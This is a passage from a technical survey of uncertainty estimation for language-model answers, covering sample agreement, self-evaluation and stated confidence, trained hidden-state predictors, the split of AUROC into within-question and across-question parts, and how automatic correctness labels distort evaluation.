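| Qwen3-8B | Eccentricity | −9.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 9.8 |
| | Degree | −0.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 15.3 |
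| | Geometric Suspicion | −0.5 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eccentricity | −2.6 | 8.2 | −7.5 | 9.2 |
| | Degree | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| | Geometric Suspicion | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 15.3 |

Geometric Suspicion and Degree each reduced errors in 15 of the 16 combinations. The average reductions were 9.2 points for Geometric Suspicion, 8.8 for Degree and 3.1 for Eccentricity. Geometric Suspicion did better than Degree in 11 combinations, but never by more than 3.7 points, and results for the same method often varied by one to three points between runs. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing the samples at all, and a plain average of similarities provides nearly all of it. The reductions would be smaller over a full set of questions, because the choice of sample makes no difference when all the samples are right or all are wrong.

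Every agreement score fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. If 19 of 20 samples wrongly name van Dijk, he is the typical answer and the correct answer, Weghorst, looks suspicious. For questions where the default answer was wrong, Phillips and colleagues measured the share of samples that were right. Geometric Suspicion helped more when that share was larger, which fits its failure with Qwen3-8B on trivia.

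Agreement can also mislead when a question has several correct answers with different meanings, because a correct but rare answer looks unusual. Long answers are also difficult for Geometric Suspicion, because a single embedding may not capture all their claims.

### The model's judgment of its own answer

A model can also rate an answer without comparing it with others. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of this at Google in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They drew four answers from the model PaLM 2 Large to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and used another model to grade the answers.

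Ren and colleagues obtained the model's judgment in two ways. For the yes-or-no score, they showed the model a question with one answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the token for "yes". This score closely follows Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), proposed in 2022, which uses the probability of "true" instead. For the multiple-choice score, they listed the candidates as A, B, C and D, asked which was correct, and recorded the probability of each letter.

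The multiple-choice format has several weaknesses. Models favour some positions in the list, so Ren and colleagues shuffled the candidates and averaged the results. Two correct candidates split the probability between them. When every candidate is wrong, the model still has to pick one and can give it a high probability, so Ren and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list and used its probability as a sign of doubt.

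For each method, they measured how often the selected answer was right, and then how well the score separated right selected answers from wrong ones across all questions:

| Score | Accuracy of selected answers | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 48.2% | 0.398 |
| Mean log-probability per token | 52.8% | 0.501 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 0.532 |
| Yes or no | 59.1% | 0.738 |
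| Select by multiple choice, then score by "yes" minus "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 |

The multiple-choice score selected answers almost as accurately as the yes-or-no score, but it was close to useless for comparing answers to different questions. The probability of an answer's letter depends on the other candidates in the list, so the same answer can score higher when the others are absurd than when one of them is good. The yes-or-no score avoids this problem because its prompt shows only one answer.

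How well self-assessment works depends heavily on the model. With GPT-3, the yes-or-no score selected the right answer 67.8% of the time, barely above log-probability's 67.2%, and its AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. P(True) also did poorly on newer reasoning models in Braun and colleagues' test, with an average AUROC of 0.567, while counting the tokens in the trace and treating longer traces as less reliable gave 0.686. These results make P(True) a poor default choice, but they do not show that self-assessment has become worse, because Braun and colleagues used different questions and prompts from Ren and colleagues.

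Stated confidence is easier to obtain because it requires only an interface that returns text. The prompt instructs the model to give a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with its answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tests how this score improves with more samples, using three open-weight models and 17 sets of questions.

With several samples, the study takes the majority answer and averages the confidence stated by the samples that gave it. Agreement is the share of all samples with the majority answer. A combined score is the plain average of the two numbers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and question sets:

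| Questions | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technology | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
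| Humanities and other subjects | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples did better than either score alone did with eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two samples can only be 1 or ½, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. The two scores also capture partly different information. Their rank correlation was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them also helped most. The exact weights made little difference as long as both scores counted.

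The especially large gain in mathematics is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends heavily on AIME. Going from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination raised the AUROC by 0.231 on AIME, but by only 0.090 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.068 on a third set. The study used only 60 AIME problems, and its estimates for them varied widely when it redrew the samples. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics would be about 0.08, close to the 0.064 in the other two groups.

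The study also tried more elaborate prompts, including a second run in which the model reread and judged its whole trace. In mathematics, the best of these judging prompts reached 0.738, compared with 0.732 for simply asking the model for its confidence. A second sample is therefore a better use of computation than a second reading. All these results concern one majority answer per question, so they apply to withholding answers and do not test whether stated confidence can be used to choose among samples.

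When stated confidence is unreliable, it is usually too high. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected answers from six open-weight reasoning models. When they used stated confidence to predict whether each answer was right or wrong, it identified only 14% of the wrong answers.

Stated confidence may still rank answers usefully. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. When the model answered nearly everything, 53% of its answers were wrong. Returning only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence cut the error rate to 32%. Among the returned answers, however, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so an operator would have to test a threshold before relying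 on it.

### Predictors trained on graded answers

While it generates text, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These lists, called hidden states, contain information that the final token probabilities may not show. Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, train a small predictor to recognise correct answers from them:

1. They generate 16 answers to each problem in a training set and grade them, by running tests for code or by comparing final results for mathematics.
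2. For each answer, they record the hidden state of the last token at the next-to-last layer. This is a list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
3. They train a small neural network to turn the list into a score between 0 and 1, high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones.
4. For a new question, they generate 16 answers, score each one and return the highest.

The network has a few million parameters and takes minutes to train. Scoring an answer takes about 0.2 milliseconds, because the model has already computed the hidden state. But the method requires open weights and a separate predictor for each model. It also needs a hidden state from after the answer, whereas the correctness probe that Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combine with entropy reads only the prompt.

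Shyamal and colleagues trained each predictor on one set of problems and tested it on another from the same field. Each cell below gives three percentages: the accuracy of the best of several token-probability scores, the accuracy of SCATR, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16.

| Model | HumanEval (code) | KodCode (code) | AIME (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
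|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.7 / 93.2 / 93.9 | 83.8 / 86.8 / 94.5 | 93.3 / 89.8 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 95.0 / 97.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.0 / 90.4 / 92.7 | 87.0 / 88.2 / 93.7 | 33.3 / 42.4 / 57.8 | 85.0 / 91.3 / 93.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 / 59.3 / 87.4 | 61.3 / 67.1 / 90.8 | 52.2 / 48.9 / 68.9 | 88.1 / 88.3 / 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.7 / 35.0 / 73.4 | 27.0 / 33.1 / 66.7 | – | – |

SCATR was more accurate in 12 of the 14 comparisons, even though each compared it with the best of several other scores. Both losses were on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the accuracy by about three points. OLMo-2-7B produced at least one working program for 73% of the HumanEval problems, but SCATR returned one for 35%, about half as many.

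SCATR scores each answer separately. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, add agreement to a trained predictor by giving it all the samples together. They feed the hidden states of the tokens in every final answer into one additional transformer layer, the kind used in language models. This layer combines information across all the samples, within each sample, and among samples whose final answers match. The predictor also receives the share of samples that agree with each answer. It averages its results over matching answers, so two solutions with the same final result get the same score. The method is therefore suitable for choosing a final answer, but not for choosing the better of two solutions that reach it.

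Kim and colleagues trained the verifier on mathematics problems with a small DeepSeek model. On AMC12, a mathematics competition, using it to choose among 64 samples gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best competing method, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. A version of the verifier that was given only one sample at a time did no better than a simple probe on hidden states, so the gain came from using the other samples and not from the larger network. The gain was consistent only with 16 or more samples. Judging 16 solutions took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a method in which a language model compares them.

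The verifier relies less than voting does on knowing which answers match. When Kim and colleagues retrained it with a program that decided at random whether two answers were the same, its accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%. But they tested the method only on mathematics, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of samples.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared a wider range of predictors on 347,496 traces covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. They trained the predictors on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others. The table shows the main types of predictor. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy.

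| Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without training | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on the hidden state at intermediate answers | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Network on token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Network on hidden states from the whole trace | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Graph network on the same hidden states | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text classifier that reads the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |

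Even the best AUROC, 0.672, means that about one pair in three is ranked in the wrong order. More complex networks on the hidden states brought little improvement. The text classifier did best and uses none of the model's internal values, so this approach could also work for a closed model whose reasoning is visible. The comparison leaves out agreement scores because generating many long traces would have taken too much compute. It also has only one answer per question, so ranking several answers to the same question needs a separate test.

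A trained predictor may also rely on length. Braun and colleagues tested a method that learns a direction in the hidden states from labelled examples. Its average AUROC was 0.688, almost the same as the 0.686 from trace length alone. When they compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.633 for the trained method and 0.524 for length. The hidden states therefore contain some information beyond length, but less than the 0.688 suggests.

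### New kinds of question

Trained predictors can lose accuracy on questions that differ from their training data, and the size of the loss depends on how different the questions are. Shyamal and colleagues trained some SCATR predictors on half of a problem set and tested them on the other half. They trained others on a different set from the same field. Over 12 comparisons, average accuracy was 71.3% with the same set and 71.7% with a different one, so training on similar problems from another set did not lower average accuracy. The amount of training data seemed to matter more. For OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, accuracy was 29.8% after training on half of that small set and 35.0% after training on the larger KodCode set.

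Moving between mathematics and code can cost much more. Shyamal and colleagues tested this with a heavier predictor, a copy of the generating model that they fine-tuned to say whether a solution is correct. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, choosing among 16 samples:

| Test set | Trained on the same field | Trained on the other field | Best token-probability score, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
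| HumanEval (code) | 63.5% | 49.6–51.3% | 56.1% |
| KodCode (code) | 68.3% | 57.9–59.2% | 61.3% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 50.4% | 43.0–45.9% | 52.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 88.9% | 88.6–89.0% | 88.1% |

On three of the four sets, a predictor trained on the wrong field did worse than a score that needs no training. The figures for code vary a lot between repetitions, so the exact losses are uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, lost at most 2.6 points. Training on both fields at once may avoid the problem. SCATR predictors trained on mathematics and code together selected programs with accuracy within 0.6 points of predictors trained on code alone.

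Training a predictor on questions from one field doesn't guarantee that its probabilities will be reliable on other questions from that field. Khanmohammadi and colleagues included medical questions in their training data, but on MedMCQA, a different medical dataset, the probabilities from nearly all their predictors had little relation to accuracy.

Braun and colleagues propose a score, U-Lens, that needs no graded answers. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each word, they find the direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce it, then subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions. They measure how closely the hidden state at the end of the reasoning aligns with the resulting direction, and multiply that by the mean token entropy of the trace. U-Lens had an average AUROC of 0.711, and about 0.69 among answers of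 similar length, both the highest of the methods they tested. They also report that it transfers to new questions more reliably than trained predictors do. U-Lens needs open weights, and because each run had only one answer per question, their test does not show whether it can choose among samples.

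## What the AUC measures, across questions and within one question

The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as a confidence threshold changes. Suppose a system returns every answer whose confidence is above the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that it returns, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it returns. Both rates rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest.

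This area equals the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the score puts in the right order. Take m correct and n incorrect answers, with no ties. When the threshold passes a correct answer, the curve moves up by 1/m. When it passes an incorrect answer, the curve moves right by 1/n and adds a strip of area. The height of the strip is the share of correct answers that score higher than this incorrect one. Adding up the n strips gives

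AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (m · n).

Suppose five answers, from highest to lowest confidence, are correct, incorrect, correct, correct and incorrect. One correct answer scores above the first incorrect answer and all three score above the second. The correct answer therefore scores higher in four of the six correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. If a correct and an incorrect answer tie, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally, so the pair counts as half.

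### What the AUROC ignores

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The calibration error was 0.178, and the AUROC was 0.825. They then fitted a rising function that converts stated confidence into a probability. The calibration error fell to 0.013, while the AUROC stayed at 0.825.

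A score can also rank answers well but give inaccurate probabilities. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes the model's hidden states as input, on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to the MATH-500 mathematics problems. The probe ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.864 versus 0.638), but its calibration error was much higher (0.398 versus 0.045). The model answered 94% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 73% of the trivia questions, and the probe's probabilities did not adjust to the higher accuracy.

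The AUROC covers all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. Suppose there are ten correct and ten incorrect answers. If one incorrect answer scores highest and the rest are in perfect order, 10 of the 100 correct-incorrect pairs are misordered and the AUROC is 0.9. Any threshold that returns an answer then returns that mistake. If instead one correct answer scores lowest and the other answers are again in perfect order, the AUROC is also 0.9, but a strict threshold can return nine correct answers without an error.

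The AUROC also doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose a threshold returns 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then 89% of the returned answers are correct if the model is right half the time, but only 30% are if it is right 5% of the time. The ROC curve and the AUROC are the same in both cases.

### Two questions with ten answers each

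Nothing in the formula requires the two answers in a pair to belong to the same question. Zhou and colleagues show why this matters with a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A score gives 1 to all ten answers to the easy question and 0 to all ten answers to the hard one. The twenty answers form 100 correct–incorrect pairs:

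| Correct answer to | Incorrect answer to | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 81 | 81 |
| easy question | easy question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| hard question | hard question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| hard question | easy question | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5, because the score is the same for every answer to a given question. The score would be useful for withholding answers to the hard question, but it would not help find the one right answer to it.

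An earlier paper, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar example, in which the score is also perfectly calibrated.

A score can do even worse within questions and still have a high pooled AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored each attempt at a problem by the share of the other attempts at that problem that were correct. This score is not practical, since it requires grading the other attempts, but it shows how high difficulty alone can push the pooled AUROC. On 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each, the pooled AUROC was 0.981, but the AUROC within a problem is always 0. If six of ten attempts are correct, each correct attempt scores 5/9, because it doesn't count itself, and each incorrect attempt scores 6/9, so every incorrect attempt ranks above every correct one.

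### Splitting the pairs

Zhou and colleagues split the pairs into those from the same question and those from different questions. Let A_same and A_diff be the shares of each kind that the score orders correctly, with ties counting half, and let N_same and N_diff be the numbers of pairs. Then

pooled AUROC = (N_same · A_same + N_diff · A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff).

In the example, A_same is 9/18, or 0.5, and A_diff is 81/82, or about 0.99. Averaging them, weighted by the 18 same-question pairs and 82 different-question pairs, again gives an AUC of 0.9. For any per-prompt score, A_same is exactly 0.5, since all answers to one question tie.

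The same-question pairs are usually a tiny minority. Suppose each of Q questions has the same number of answers, and the model gets a share r of the answers to a given question right. The fraction of all correct–incorrect pairs that come from a single question is

(average of r(1 − r)) / (Q · r̄(1 − r̄)),

where r̄ is the average of r over the questions. The average of r(1 − r) can never exceed r̄(1 − r̄), so this fraction is at most 1/Q. With 30 questions it is at most 3.3%, and with 198 it is at most 0.5%. Drawing more answers per question does not help, because the number of answers cancels out.

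The tests of LoRU and U-Lens use one answer per question, so they contain no pairs of answers to the same question. Bulut points out that no AUROC from such a test, however high, can by itself show that a score contains any information about the particular attempt.

### Measurements on five models

To measure both parts, Zhou and colleagues generated 512 answers to each question with each of five open-weight models: two from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 4, and GPT-OSS-20B. The questions were the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Of the 660,480 answers, 641,173 were usable, which mainly required a final result that a program could extract. They scored every answer with the logit gap, self-certainty, negative entropy and maximum log-probability, using the 20 most probable tokens at each step and averaging over the whole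 trace. All figures below are averages over the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets.

| Score | Same-question pairs in order | Different-question pairs in order | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC is almost identical to the AUROC for different-question pairs. Perfectly ordering the answers within every question, without changing the order of answers to different questions, would have raised the logit gap's pooled AUROC by only about 0.004. Entropy has a pooled AUROC of 0.707 but is close to chance on same-question pairs.

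The different-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

### Within-question AUROC and the C-index

A_same gives every pair equal weight, so a few questions can dominate it. A question with 256 correct and 256 incorrect answers has 65,536 pairs, while one with 511 correct answers and one incorrect answer has 511. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the within-question AUROC, which is the unweighted mean of the AUROCs for each question that has both correct and incorrect answers. For the logit gap, it is 0.615, slightly above the A_same of 0.583.

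For the larger Gemma model, the within-question AUROC is 0.568, but it drops to 0.498, no better than chance, when all pairs are weighted equally. The score must therefore work better on questions where one outcome is rare than on those the model gets right about half the time.

To compare questions, they use the concordance index (C-index), a measure from medical statistics. They average the confidence of all the answers to each question, then pair questions that the model answers with different accuracy. The C-index is the share of these pairs in which the question with higher accuracy also has higher average confidence, with ties counting half. In the example of two questions, the only pair is in the right order, so the C-index is 1.

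The logit gap has a C-index of 0.740, lower than its 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions. This is probably because the C-index gives full weight to pairs of questions with nearly equal accuracy. Two questions with accuracies of 51% and 49% count as much as one that the model always solves and one that it never solves. Pairs of single answers come disproportionately from questions that are far apart in difficulty, which are easier to order.

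The target of the C-index is the model's accuracy on a question, while that of the within-question AUROC is the correctness of a single answer, so the gap between 0.740 and 0.615 does not measure a difference in performance on one task. Part of the gap comes from questions that the model always or never gets right. These questions are often easy to order and count towards the C-index, but they have no within-question AUROC. Zhou and colleagues therefore recomputed the C-index using only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, which left 865 of the 1,290 model-question pairs.

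| Score | Within-question AUROC | C-index, all questions | C-index, mixed outcomes only | 95% interval for the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 | −0.007 to 0.112 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 | −0.011 to 0.105 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.022 to 0.134 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.606 | 0.022 to 0.135 |

The remaining gap is small and could be zero for the two best scores, but it is still clear for entropy and maximum log-probability. The claim that token probabilities reveal more about difficulty than about correctness therefore depends partly on which questions are in the test. The restriction also discards questions that a deployed system would receive, including those the model never solves, for which it should withhold its answer. The full C-index is therefore more realistic for deciding which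 questions to answer, provided that real users ask a similar mix.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the results for the logit gap:

| Model | Within-question AUROC | C-index, all questions | C-index, mixed outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.498 |
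| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.621 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, none of the four scores has a within-question AUROC above 0.53, so choosing among its answers by average token confidence is nearly random. The larger Gemma model reverses the usual pattern on mixed questions, though the interval for that difference is very wide. The best score also varies by model. Within questions, entropy is at chance for both Qwen models, but its AUROC is 0.666 for the smaller Gemma model, slightly better than the logit gap's.

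### Where each signal lies in a trace

Information about difficulty appears early in a trace, while information about correctness is stronger near the end. Zhou and colleagues compared the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens, the last 1,000 and the whole trace:

| Measure | First 1,000 tokens | Last 1,000 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-question AUROC | 0.500 | 0.626 | 0.615 |
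| C-index | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens are almost as good as the whole trace for ranking questions, but they don't help rank answers to the same question, where all five models scored between 0.489 and 0.514. This is plausible because traces for the same question start from the same prompt, and many may not yet have taken the step that makes them right or wrong. Shorter prefixes are less informative, with a C-index of 0.578 for the first 100 tokens and 0.691 for the first 500.

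The end of the trace contains both kinds of information, and a short stretch is enough for correctness. The within-question AUROC was 0.639 with the last 100 tokens and 0.638 with the last 500, compared with 0.611 with a 30,000-token window, which covered nearly every trace. The advantage is far from universal. With the logit gap, the last 1,000 tokens did better than the whole trace in 9 of the 15 combinations, but did worse for the larger Gemma model (0.533 against 0.568). With entropy, they did better in 14 of 15.

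The final answer does not explain the advantage. When Zhou and colleagues removed its tokens from the last 1,000, the within-question AUROC hardly changed, from 0.626 to 0.628. When they divided the summary that follows the reasoning into quarters, the AUROC was 0.537 in the first quarter and 0.621 in the last, while the C-index showed no such rise. Position alone may not be the cause, because the content of a summary also changes as it goes on. For every model, scores from the reasoning or the whole summary ranked questions better than scores from the final answer alone. Zhou and colleagues use these differences in a voting method that sets the number of answers to generate based on early confidence and weights the votes by late confidence.

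### The same gap in hidden-state probes

Token probabilities might be a poor source of information about correctness. Hidden states contain more, and probes trained on them often have pooled AUROCs above 0.9. Xi and colleagues tested whether such a probe can also rank answers to the same question. They trained it on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state just after the reasoning ends and before the final answer begins. They then used two reasoning models to generate ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four factual question sets.

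| Model | Question set | Questions with both outcomes | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-question, probe | Within-question, answer frequency | Within-question, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| | EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| | NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
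| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| | EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| | NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |

In every row, the probe is better than chance within questions but well below its pooled figure. Across all mixed questions, its within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Answer frequency, which needs no training or access to hidden states, scored 0.637 and 0.669. Stated confidence was the weakest, at 0.596 and 0.544. Reading too early in the trace cannot explain the probe's weakness within questions, because the probe read the model's state after the reasoning was complete.

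Several papers had reported that hidden states predict whether a trace will succeed, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95, and one reported 0.84 after only four tokens. Bulut rebuilt that probe as closely as possible, using 128 mathematics problems and a small DeepSeek model. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome. The within-question AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

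The pooled AUC fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state at first reflects the prompt, and so the difficulty of the problem, but reflects it less as the model writes. Zhou and colleagues found difficulty easier to detect as they included more tokens from the beginning. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues averaged token probabilities over hundreds of tokens, while this probe read only the last few hidden states at each position.

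A probe trained on answers pooled across questions is likely to learn question difficulty, so the training might explain why it fails within questions. Bulut tested this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes what all attempts at the problem have in common. The within-question AUROC was then 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The hidden states do contain some information about the individual attempt, but most of it came from three problems on which failures were rare. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. It is not yet known whether the same training would help a probe applied at the end of a trace.

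When a test has only one answer per question, a weaker way to control for difficulty is to measure how much a score improves a prediction based on the question alone. Bulut did this for two small models, with a baseline that used the difficulty level, the topic and simple features of the problem's text. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. With so few test problems, the true change could be anything from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.17.

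Another way is to compare only answers to equally hard questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. The paper's method, which draws on a model's record on past tasks, had an AUROC 0.08 higher than stated confidence over all pairs and 0.05 higher among pairs of equal difficulty. Even the 0.05 lead may reflect knowledge of which questions are hard for the model being scored, rather than of the individual attempt. A question can be easy for the three other models and hard for that one, and the paper attributes the gain to knowledge of this kind.

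### Which AUROC for which decision

The within-question AUROC is the relevant figure for choosing among samples. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion for patients grouped by hospital. They distinguish pairs of patients within one hospital from pairs across hospitals, and argue that the within-hospital figure matters most when doctors use a risk model to decide which patients to treat in a particular hospital. In best-of-N selection, the question corresponds to the hospital.

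Taubenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence that the within-question measure predicts usefulness better than calibration does. They compared four ways of obtaining confidence, averaged over nine models and four question sets. A stated yes or no was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling, but it ordered only 52.2% of same-question pairs correctly. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030 and ordered 62.3% correctly. When they used the scores to weight votes, P(True) helped most and the stated yes or no helped least. The within-question measure ranked all four methods in the order of how much they helped. A random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24, so this supports the argument but doesn't settle it. The accuracy gained from selection also depends on the number of samples and how many of them are right.

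The pooled AUROC is the better guide for withholding answers when the system generates one per question, because it counts how well a score recognises hard questions, which is a large part of the task. However, it depends on the mix of questions, so the same score can look worse on a set of uniformly hard ones. Mixing several test sets can instead make a score look better than it is. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that a score can get a high pooled AUROC merely by tracking which subset of a benchmark is easiest, and that pooling can reverse the order of two methods. An operator who serves only one kind of question should therefore look at the AUROC on that kind alone.

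The C-index suits decisions about a question as a whole, such as whether to generate more samples or pass the question to a stronger model. A system can make these decisions from the first part of a trace, before it has an answer.

A system that picks the best of several answers and then decides whether to return it needs a score that ranks answers well both within a question and across questions. Its designers can measure the within-question AUROC on all the samples. They can then measure the across-question AUROC on only the selected answers, as Ren and colleagues did for PaLM 2, because the system could return only those.

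## How correctness labels and test sets distort the AUC

Both kinds of AUROC, within a question and across questions, are computed as if the correctness labels were right. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, that answer is compared with the answers marked right instead of those marked wrong, and a score that correctly rated it as reliable gets a lower AUROC. The AUROC also depends on how many errors the model made and on which questions it made them.

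### Ways to label a free-text answer

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Only six used human correctness labels. Some papers used several methods, and in total 26 used a language model as judge, 19 measured word overlap with a reference answer, 14 looked for an exact or near-exact match, and 11 measured similarity of meaning. Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, 14 checked them against human judgments.

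The most common overlap measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers designed for rating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Precision divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer, and recall divides it by the length of the reference. Their harmonic mean, F1, is twice the length of the sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. Papers usually count an answer as correct if its F1 reaches 0.3 or 0.5. For the World Cup question, with "Wout Weghorst" as the reference:

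| Answer | Truth | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | correct | 1.00 | 1 |
| "The Dutch player who scored from open play against Argentina was Wout Weghorst." | correct | 0.27 | 1 |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | incorrect | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | incorrect | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, F1 can reject a correct sentence and accept an answer that hedges between two names. With a two-word reference, an answer longer than 11 words fails even if it is correct. Recall doesn't penalise length, but it accepts any answer that mentions the right name.

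BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of up to four words. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that widely used software returns a BLEU of zero if either text has fewer than four words. The answer "Wout Weghorst" would therefore be marked wrong even if it matched the reference answer exactly.

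Embedding methods compare meanings instead of words. A neural network turns the answer and the reference answer into vectors, and the answer counts as correct if the vectors are close enough. This handles paraphrases better, but two sentences that differ only in a name can also be close, and the results depend heavily on the threshold.

A language model can judge whether an answer means the same as the reference, as in SimpleQA. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people rate each of 450 answers. A prompted judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed most closely with the human ratings. Model judges still make mistakes, and their verdicts can change with the prompt or between runs.

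Exact checks, such as unit tests for code, avoid this problem where they exist. A program can also check whether a text meets stated constraints, such as a required word count.

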